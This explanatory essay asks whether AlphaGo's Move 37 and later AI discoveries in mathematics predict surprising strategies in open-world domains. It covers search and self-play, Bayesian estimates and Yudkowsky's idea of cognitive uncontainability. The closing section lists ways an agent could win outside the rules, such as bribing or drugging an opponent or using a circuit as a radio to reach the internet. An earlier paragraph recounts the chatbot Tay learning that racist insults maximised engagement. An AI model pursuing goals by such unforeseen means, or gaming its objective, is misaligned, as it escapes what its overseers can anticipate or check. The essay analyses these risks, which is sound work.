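# Whether surprising strategies in closed games predict surprises in the open world

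## Closed games, open domains and what one can show about the other

Move 37 is a move that the program AlphaGo played on 10 March 2016, in the second game of its Go match against Lee Sedol in Seoul. Go is an ancient Chinese board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Lee, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, was among the strongest players in the game's history. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google, developed AlphaGo, which won the match four games to one. Move 37 has since become the standard example of a machine finding something that human experts had overlooked. Researchers disagree about how much one can infer from it about science, politics or other fields where nobody has written down the rules.

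### The move and the reaction to it

Lee had just played a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo, playing black, answered diagonally next to it on the fifth line, a move Go players call a shoulder hit. Players usually object to a shoulder hit this far from the edge because it gives the opponent solid territory along the side.

According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an account by someone watching live, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, at first thought the move was a transmission error. He later called it creative and unique. Lee took an unusually long time to reply. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's co-founder and head, calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, because the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves later. Another professional, An Younggil, admired the move but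 thought Lee's reply was exquisite, and he judged that control of the game passed back and forth several times before the endgame. It is therefore hard to say how much this one move contributed to the win.

Top players later copied the machine, which is better evidence because their results were at stake. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes how Ke Jie, then the world number one, opened a game against AlphaGo in May 2017 by claiming a corner at the "3:3 point", a placement that AlphaGo favoured but that was rare among Go players. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned Go and chess from the rules alone, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) says that AlphaZero's strategies changed the way people play both games.

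The most commonly cited figure for Move 37 comes from Google, which wrote just after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. This is an estimate of how rare the move was, not how good it was. With 36 stones down, the board still had more than 300 empty points. Most were terrible places to play, and a strong player would choose those about as rarely. It is harder to find a rare move that helps to win. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, so human players find such moves too.

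AlphaGo had found moves that people had learned not to play, and Google concluded in the same post that similar technology had huge potential to find solutions people don't see in other areas.

### What makes a game closed

Go is a *closed game*, meaning a task with fixed, fully known rules, a set list of legal moves and an exact way to score the result. Players see the whole position in Go and chess, but a closed game does not require this. Poker is a closed game even though players hide their cards, because its rules are fixed and counting the chips gives an exact score.

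In an *open-world domain*, the rules are partly unknown, nobody can list all the possible actions, and someone has to observe the results in the world. Examples include treating a disease and negotiating a treaty. A delegate in a treaty negotiation can leak a draft, walk out, or bring in an uninvited country. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about what he calls rich domains starts from this kind of freedom. Silver and Sutton make a similar distinction between "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" and open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill defined. Many tasks fall in between.

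A program looking for new strategies can use a *simulator*, a program that computes what would follow from an action, to try the action without acting in the world. For Go, a short program that applies the rules is a perfect simulator, because it computes exactly the position that would result on a real board. A driving simulator may leave out things that happen on real roads, such as a bird flying straight at the car's camera.

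*Evaluation* is the procedure that scores a result. When AlphaZero played chess, a win counted as plus one, a draw as zero and a loss as minus one, regardless of what anyone thought of the moves. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a mistake, so if DeepMind had trained the program on their verdicts, the training would have pushed it away from playing that move. Silver and Sutton argue more generally that if human raters judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the system can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue. Many open-world domains offer little except such judgements, at least in the short run.

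A *surprising strategy* is a course of action that works and that competent experts had not considered or had rejected.

### Which problems outside games are suitable

Hassabis has been fairly precise about where he expects these methods to succeed. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, listed three conditions for a suitable problem:

- a massive combinatorial search space, meaning far too many combinations to check one by one;
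- a clear objective function, meaning a number to push up or down;
- lots of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

Hassabis (2025) explains the reasoning in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, a lecture he gave in Cambridge the following March. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many to search by brute force, but they have structure that a neural network can learn and use to steer the search towards promising lines. The objective in a game is to win or to maximise the score. For a natural system it might be to minimise free energy, an example from *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google colleague. Hassabis also loosened the third condition there, saying that a simulator might be "available or learnable". This is a considerable change, since a program that learns its simulator from data can learn it wrongly.

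His main example is protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. An average protein could take about 10^300 shapes. DeepMind started on the problem almost as soon as the team returned from Seoul. It had no perfect simulator of folding, but decades of laboratory work had produced about 170,000 known structures to learn from. It also had a good test in CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these structures to within about the width of an atom.

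AlphaFold shows that methods of this family can do important work outside games. It is less direct evidence about surprising strategies, because it predicts something nature already does. Researchers could check its predictions without carrying out a plan against an opponent or a changing environment.

DeepMind's record also has a selection problem, because the company looks for problems that meet Hassabis's conditions. Its successes therefore come mostly from problems with a clear objective and good data, a simulator or both. Even a long list of such successes could reveal little about problems that have none of these. Hassabis says that many problems fit his conditions, including many important ones in science, and he may well be right, but that leaves open whether winning an election fits.

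### Hopes and doubts after the match

People were making larger claims for these methods even before Lee's match. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer suggested that future programs might answer social questions "that can be expressed as games", such as national politics and climate negotiations. After the match, Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* named financial markets, medical diagnostics, robotics and warfare as places to apply trial-and-error learning, given "sufficient labeled data". Both claims depend heavily on their conditions. Expressing national politics as a game, with its moves and scoring, would already solve a large part of the problem.

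John Langford of Microsoft Research objected to the excitement over AlphaGo in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, calling the mastery of Go a great accomplishment but "quite far from everything". He noted that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had done unimpressively on about a quarter of them. He guessed that it explored only locally, by making small random departures from what it already did. Such a system will struggle to find a payoff that comes only after many unrewarded steps.

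Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) is the fullest early statement of the doubts. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told the magazine. The researchers it interviewed gave several reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

Noam Brown, who built poker programs, stressed that most strategic situations in life, unlike chess and Go, hide information from each side. Hidden information proved a smaller obstacle than it looked. Brown's program Libratus had already beaten four professionals at two-player no-limit poker, finishing $1.7 million ahead after 20 days. Quanta described the video game StarCraft II, with its fog of war and thousands of moves, as still beyond AI, but by 2025 Silver and Sutton listed it among the games where learning programs had equalled or exceeded people.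 All of these were closed games, though, which a program could play against itself as many times as its makers' computing power allowed.

Domingos was concerned about the choice of objective. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life, but there is no agreed formula for doing all three. A simple formula may be worse than none. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to engage people on Twitter, and according to Domingos, it learned that racist insults did this best. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. In a sense, Tay had found a surprising strategy for maximising a score that its makers did not really want maximised.

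Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, pointed out that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her simulators captured the basic physics but missed the details of touching a surface, so a robot arm had to practice with a real bottle even to screw on a cap. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, added that a perfect model of an environment is hugely different from a learned estimate of one, especially when the reality is complex. This objection has held up better than Brown's. Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton are enthusiasts, yet they too wrote in 2025 that the agents of the game era "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. They expect new agents to cross it by learning from the real consequences of their actions.

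### Three claims in one

When someone argues from Move 37 to an open-world domain, they are usually making three claims at once:

1. Better strategies exist that the experts have missed.
2. A machine can find them.
3. They work when someone carries them out.

In Go, it is hard to separate the existence of a better strategy from finding it and showing that it works. AlphaGo tried out continuations under the exact rules of the game it was playing, so a move that really won in the simulator also won on the board, and finding such a move was nearly the same as showing that it worked. In an open domain, any of the three can fail on its own. There may be a much better way to run a peace negotiation that no machine will find, because nobody can stage a million negotiations. Or a machine may find a plan that succeeds with simulated diplomats but fails with real ones.

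Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a result in Go should change anyone's mind about each claim. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is about equally probable either way has a ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds, however impressive it is.

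I use negotiation as the open domain and start each claim at 50%. The second claim assumes that the first is true, and the third assumes that the first two are. The probabilities below are illustrative, and I can check them only against the reasoning that follows.

| Claim about negotiation | What happened in Go | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability |
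|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts have missed better strategies | Go experts had missed strong moves | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
| A machine can find them | A machine found the moves | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% |
| They work when carried out | The moves worked on the board | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |

The first ratio is high because Go players had good conditions for learning, with fixed rules, a clear result after every game and centuries of professional play to study. If experts in general tended to use up the good ideas in their field, Go players should have been among the first to do so, but they hadn't. Negotiators get vaguer feedback and far fewer rounds of practice, so it would be odd if they had missed fewer good ideas.

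The same conditions weaken the evidence for the second claim. Exact rules and instant scoring are what a search program needs, so a machine might well succeed at Go even if machines are hopeless at finding new ways to negotiate. The ratio is still a little above 1 because Go showed that a program can learn to navigate an enormous space of options, which would be useful in any domain. The ratio for the third claim is lower still. The simulator matched the real game exactly, so the moves' success is very weak evidence about plans that must carry over from a simulator to a world it doesn't fully match.

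Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that the whole argument holds, which rises from 12.5% to about 25%. Nearly all of the rise comes from the first claim. If the other two had stayed at 50%, the chance would still have reached 22%.

The 0.10 in the first row may be too low. Go has so many positions that people were perhaps bound to miss things, even if experts in smaller or simpler fields miss very little. Raising that figure to 0.40 cuts the ratio to 2 and the updated probability to 67%. The first claim would also be true if the missed strategies were only slightly better.

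More victories in closed games would barely change the probability of the second and third claims, since the likelihood ratios would stay close to 1. Results from domains without the aids could change it a lot. Suppose a program with no simulator, and only slow and noisy results to learn from, has a 50% chance of finding a better negotiating method if the second claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A success would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the claim's probability from 50% to 91%. A failure would be weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.50 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53, and would lower the probability from 50% to 34%.

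## How search with exact rules and cheap checks finds what experts miss

AlphaGo found Move 37 by combining two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero, which also learned shogi (Japanese chess), combines the same parts more simply. The networks make quick guesses about moves and positions, which the search can override.

### Two networks and a search

A *policy network* takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. This probability, the move's *prior*, is a quick guess at how promising the move is before the program looks ahead. AlphaGo's policy network learned first from databases of human games, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, so its priors began as estimates of what a strong human would play. AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, used no human games and began with random play.

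A *value network* takes a position and estimates the final result as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so the program doesn't have to play every line out to the end. In AlphaZero, one network produces both the priors and the value.

The *tree search* tests these guesses by looking ahead. In each simulation, the program picks a move from the current position, applies the rules to get the next position, picks a reply for the other side, and continues until it reaches a position it has not examined. The value network scores that position, and the program uses the score to update the running average for every move that led there. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often in these simulations.

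A lot depends on which move each simulation picks. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a preference for moves with a high prior, a high average value and few visits so far. As a formula, the program picks the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

where

- Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move;
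- P is the move's prior;
- N is the number of visits to the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves from that position;
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

Suppose that c is 5 and that the program has run 10,000 simulations from an even position. Its favourite move has a prior of 0.5, 9,000 visits and an average value of 0. Another move has no visits and a prior of 0.0001, the same 1 in 10,000 that Google quoted for Move 37. With no results to average, its Q also starts at 0. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the scores are:

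- favourite: 0 + 5 × 0.5 × 100 / 9,001 ≈ 0.028
- unvisited move: 0 + 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.050

The next simulation goes to the unvisited move, even though its prior is 5,000 times lower. If the value network scores the new position at −0.1, the move's score falls to about −0.075 and the search doesn't return to it for a long time, but if the value is +0.1, the score rises to about 0.125 and the search returns immediately. The bonus from the prior shrinks with every visit, so the move's score soon depends mostly on its average value. If that average holds at 0.1, and ignoring the other moves, the move will overtake the favourite after about 9,000 more simulations and the program will play it. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in chess, so this would take a fraction of a second.

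If the favourite had been doing well, with an average value of 0.3, the search would not have tried the strange move until it had run roughly 370,000 simulations. A low prior therefore delays a move but doesn't rule it out, and more computing power shortens the delay. A professional who learned as a child that a certain move is bad, however, may never consider it again.

### Training by self-play

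A search that looks ahead chooses better moves than the policy network does alone, and AlphaZero's training uses this to improve the network. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing every move by search. At the end the rules give the result: +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log P

where z is the result of the game, v is the value that the network had estimated, and π is the share of the search's visits that each move received. (There is also a small penalty for large network weights.) The first term pulls the value estimates towards what really happened. If the network put a position at +0.6 and the program went on to lose from there, the error is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. The other term pulls the priors towards the search's choices. If a move with a prior of 5% got 60% of the visits, training pushes its prior up towards 60%.

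The next search starts from these better guesses and can use its visits to look further ahead. A move that the program first rated as very unlikely can thus become one of the first it examines. AlphaZero ran only 800 simulations per move in training, too few to reach most moves with tiny priors, so DeepMind also added random noise to the priors to make the search try some of them.

Silver and colleagues give these figures for the training runs:

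| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Time to pass an earlier champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |

The short times are a bit misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the games, at a rate of about 1,360 a second in chess. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero played that many in a little over two minutes.

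Producing experience at this rate requires exact rules. AlphaZero uses them to compute the position after each move, recognise the end of the game and score the result. An error in any of these steps would affect the network's training, and the search would tend to favour moves that exploited the error.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its neural networks let it ignore nearly all lines of play and concentrate on the rest.

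### How much room the experts had left

AlphaZero's training also shows that the experts had got a lot right. AlphaZero independently discovered all 12 of the most popular human chess openings and played them often, so any room for improvement was mostly outside these openings.

Go has the best evidence of how much room for improvement experts had left, because records of professional games cover the years before and after superhuman programs appeared. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare each move's chance of winning with those of the program's own alternatives, generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. After superhuman programs appeared, human decisions became significantly better.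 Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

Players could have raised their grades just by copying, because the program that graded their moves has much in common with the programs they had been studying. But these programs comfortably beat the best humans, so their ratings are a decent guide to which moves win. The timing can't prove that AI caused the improvement, and the study suggests only that the programs may have prompted players to break with tradition. The study does give fairly strong evidence that professionals had been missing better moves for decades.

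Some of what experts missed was probably too deep for anyone to calculate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the part that people could learn. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's network and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at solving such positions. Four players make a small sample, and solving positions chosen to illustrate a concept is easier than spotting the concept in a tournament. Still, the grandmasters could not have learned these concepts if the concepts depended on calculations only a machine can do, so the world's best players had missed ideas that people were able to learn.

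### From moves to programs

DeepMind then applied the method to the design of algorithms, starting with matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is among the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method for two 2-by-2 matrices needs eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His trick, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

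AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built on AlphaZero, searched for such shortcuts by playing a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to the recipe, and the goal is to complete a correct recipe in as few moves as possible. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve searched through computer programs instead of playing a game.

| System | What it searched | What scored a candidate | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
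| AlphaTensor (2022) | Recipes for multiplying matrices | The number of multiplications in a correct recipe | 4-by-4 matrices in 47 multiplications, in arithmetic with only 0 and 1 |
| FunSearch (2023) | Short programs that build mathematical objects | The size of the valid object a program built | 512 points in eight dimensions, three positions per dimension, with no three in a line; the old record was 496 |
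| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Longer programs of many kinds | A scoring program written by the user | 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications |

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop, which resembles natural selection. The system keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and the evaluator runs and scores the results. The language model does roughly the job of AlphaZero's policy network, guessing what is worth trying. But it can write any program instead of choosing from a list, so the set of possible actions is open even though the score is exact.

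Someone has to supply that score, which is often harder than it looks. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) follows experts who used AlphaEvolve on their own problems. These problems suited the method, and running an evaluator took little compute. But to design one, the experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions.

AlphaTensor's result was also smaller than it sounded. A shortcut for small matrices can multiply large ones too, by treating blocks of a large matrix as single numbers. Theorists measure such methods by the *exponent*, which is 2.81 for Strassen's trick because it multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.81 operations. AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices give an exponent of about 2.78, and theorists had already reached about 2.37 by other routes. AlphaTensor aimed at practical gains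 for particular sizes, as Kowatek's *Matrix multiplication breakthrough could lead to faster, more efficient AI models* explains, while theorists were trying to lower the exponent for matrices of every size.

### The unit distance problem

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous problems in mathematics without an evaluator that scored each attempt. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a way to scale the grid that gives slightly more, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The number of pairs would be at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

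The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This gain is small, but any fixed gain refutes the conjecture.

The construction starts from Erdős's grid, which corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are a unit apart when their difference has size 1, so more numbers of size 1 mean more such pairs. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of ever larger number systems with many more numbers of size 1. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, but hardly anyone expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane.

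Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Thomas Bloom, explains why people had missed it. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think other number systems were worth a long effort, and know enough of the relevant number theory to finish. If one specialist in ten met each of these conditions, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The argument is much like a move with a very low prior, which a system will sometimes find if it can spend time on unpromising ideas.

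Another of the nine, Timothy Gowers, first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer trying lots of things and getting lucky. He proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. A ten-bit hint picks out one of about a thousand possibilities, which a searcher can try one by one, while a forty-bit hint picks out one of about a trillion. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, but Gowers had never thought to try it. He guessed that the full set of hints for this result was fairly short.

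OpenAI's model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. It produced the proof in one go. But OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so this was the best result from many attempts.

A computer could also check the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. That version assumes two older theorems without proving them.

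### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible in a small enough region around any point. According to the conjecture, the whole map must then be reversible.

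Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It takes the numbers x, y and z to three new ones:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
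- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second gives −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map sends both points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The only other requirement is that the determinant is the same everywhere, and a short calculation shows that it is always −2. Ramos and colleagues had confirmed the result with a proof checker by the end of the day.

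In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. The determinant could have had about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which had to cancel, and each polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

The cancellation happens because the counterexample is a disguised version of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and a cubic with three separate roots splits into such a pair in three ways, which is why several points end up in the same place. This structure counts against the idea that the AI just tried huge numbers of formulas. Something must have steered it towards a structured part of the search space, though we can't tell from the finished formula how much of the steering came from the people involved.

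### Larger searches and a proof about every algorithm

OpenAI's next big result took far more computing. In September 2026 the company published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The flow starts out smooth, and TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* specifies that a smooth outside force acts on it. The problem was one of six still open on a list that offers $1 million for each solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged the proof the most important yet from an AI model, by a significant margin.

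About 10,000 AI agents worked on it and reached a solution 88 hours after the first one started. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on this problem, roughly as much text as a million long books. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars".

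OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had already been solved, and a dispute over credit followed. The rumours also matter for judging the discovery, because knowing that a hard problem has just become solvable is a useful hint in Gowers's sense. It means that a large effort may succeed. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems, so the company was also attempting several at once.

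The last of the four results also concerned matrix multiplication. By 2026, theorists had lowered the exponent to 2.371177. It cannot go below 2, since the product of two n×n matrices has n² entries, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes reaching 2 as the goal of the field. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Within the month, Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) presented an explicit algorithm, and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reached the same bound by an independent construction.

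Pass shows how the saving arises. Part of OpenAI's proof is a way to multiply polynomials in bulk. Pass generalises it so that c multiplications yield c + 2 products, at the price of slightly longer inputs. Repeating the trick in many variables gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already lower than the record reached after decades of work. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

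Nobody will use the algorithm, which Pass calls "galactic" because the constants that the exponent leaves out are enormous. The exponent is an exact target, but searching for the lowest one puts no limit on those constants. An engineer who wanted faster software would have had to specify a different target.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4, which rules out the hoped-for value of 2. It also released a version of the result in Lean. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the 111-page argument. The proof starts by assuming that an algorithm with a lower exponent exists, then uses that algorithm to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly until it is smaller than a separate theorem allows.

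This lower bound weakens any reassurance drawn from Gowers's relief. The unit distance and Jacobian results were counterexamples, which a system might in principle find by luck, but a lower bound covers every possible algorithm, so no single example can establish it. Gowers had bet in May that progress wasn't about to stop and that solutions that were harder to dismiss would soon arrive.

### Whether mathematics is a closed game

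The AI systems behind these four results lacked several of the conditions AlphaZero had. They had no opponent to simulate and no fixed list of moves to choose from, since a proof can use objects and methods from any part of mathematics. OpenAI's unit distance model was also not a specialised system, and the company used the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on several unrelated problems. All four results did have one condition in common with AlphaZero, an exact check that takes far less work than the discovery. The Jacobian counterexample takes minutes to check by hand, and checking the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours of machine time, after thousands of agents had worked on it for 88 hours.

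OpenAI takes the optimistic view that general models now make discoveries in open-ended spaces. It argues that a model that can hold a long argument together and connect distant fields should also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. The best support for this view is that the unit distance model wrote its proof in one go, and mathematicians checked it only afterwards. AlphaZero, by contrast, received an exact score after each of its millions of games. The unit distance model had to distinguish good ideas from bad ones without such a score while it worked, which is a kind of judgement that negotiators and generals also need.

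A sceptic can answer that mathematics is still very close to a closed game. Nobody could list every possible step in advance, but Lean has fixed rules, software can test whether any step is legal, and the final verdict is pass or fail. The models' judgement may also come from exact checks during training, because AI companies commonly train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can verify. And that judgement is not reliable by itself. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of which had been checked in Lean, after a sign error was discovered. Mathematicians can discard such failures with little harm, which is usually not possible for a government that has acted on a bad plan.

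I think the optimist is right that these results are stronger evidence than Go was that machines can find better strategies elsewhere. In the negotiation example, the probability that machines can find better ways to negotiate was 54% after Go. Suppose results like these had a 90% chance of appearing by now if machines can do this, and a 50% chance if they can't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, which raises the probability to 68%. Someone who thinks that training on checkable problems explains nearly all of the models' skill might replace the 50% with 80%, which would raise the probability to only 57%.

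The probability that such strategies would work in practice stays at about 51% on either view. A proof that passes the check is already a finished result, so it is almost no evidence about whether plans that still have to work on other people will succeed.

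## Strategies outside the rules

AlphaGo won with legal moves, and the AI systems that solved open problems in mathematics had to use valid steps. In an open-world domain, a plan can also succeed in a way that nobody thought to forbid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, expects bigger surprises in such domains than in games. He gave his reasons in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), which he wrote during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

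### Rich domains and the air conditioner

Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

- It has too many strategies, with too little regularity, for us to find all of the best ones by searching.
- What we know about how it works doesn't easily let us prove that an event can't happen or that a goal is out of reach.

Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition, since a child can learn to play it perfectly. Go meets the first, but its rules still put hard limits on what can happen. No player, however clever, can place two stones in one turn. The human brain and the internet are much richer, because nobody knows everything that could affect them.

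An agent in a rich domain may be *cognitively uncontainable*, meaning that we can't foresee all the strategies it might use. AlphaGo examined far more possibilities than a professional has time to consider, so it often chose a move that the professional hadn't evaluated. With *strong cognitive uncontainability*, the agent also knows facts that we don't, and we wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if somebody showed it to us.

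Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Suppose this person has enough computing power to search vast numbers of proposals but can judge them only by 11th-century knowledge. Letting water run through the house and evaporate might look promising, because sweat cools the skin. A diagram of an air conditioner would look like nonsense, because the person doesn't know how pressure and heat are related. More computing power would produce more diagrams but wouldn't make this one look any better.

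Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had shown the same thing on a small scale. Professionals saw its exact moves and still couldn't tell they were strong, sometimes even afterwards. He argued that if this can happen in Go, whose rules people know completely, "we should expect even more magic from superhuman reasoning" in a complicated domain whose rules are partly unknown.

Unknown rules make things harder for the machine too, because it can't compute where a strange plan leads the way AlphaGo could. People learned how gases behave by doing experiments, and an 11th-century genius probably could not have invented the air conditioner by thought alone. An AI system has a better chance where people have already collected the relevant facts but haven't put them together, as with the unit distance problem. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for domains that require new measurements first.

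It also matters whether people can check a strategy. If a result is quick to check, as the Jacobian counterexample is, they can recognise it even though they had missed it. Otherwise they are in the position of the 11th-century reader, and nearly every incomprehensible diagram really is nonsense. Yudkowsky had this problem with AlphaGo. After it lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post. He guessed that most of the program's "stupid" moves were too smart for humans to understand, and that a few were actually stupid.

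### Winning at chess without chess moves

Yudkowsky also helped create Arbital, an online encyclopedia that explains these ideas. Its article *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real-world game of chess that aren't chess moves. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, shoot them, switch the pieces while they look away, or pay off the referees. In the most exotic example, a program makes a badly designed circuit behave as a radio and uses it to reach the internet.

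The article's formal claim is more modest than its list. It says people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are extremely limited. This is a rule for caution, not an estimate of how often such a system would find a winning option.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives two reasons a program can surprise people. The program may be smarter than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. A program may also be less capable than people overall but search where they don't look. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read in the second way.

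When a smarter program surprises people, they should expect it to keep beating them. A less capable program that searches unusual strategies may surprise them once and be useless at everything else.

### Circuits that used more than their wiring

The radio in Arbital's list has a real precedent in experiments with evolved hardware. A classic evolutionary algorithm works like AlphaEvolve, but it starts from random designs and changes the better ones at random instead of having a language model rewrite them. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used one to configure a 10-by-10 corner of logic cells on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

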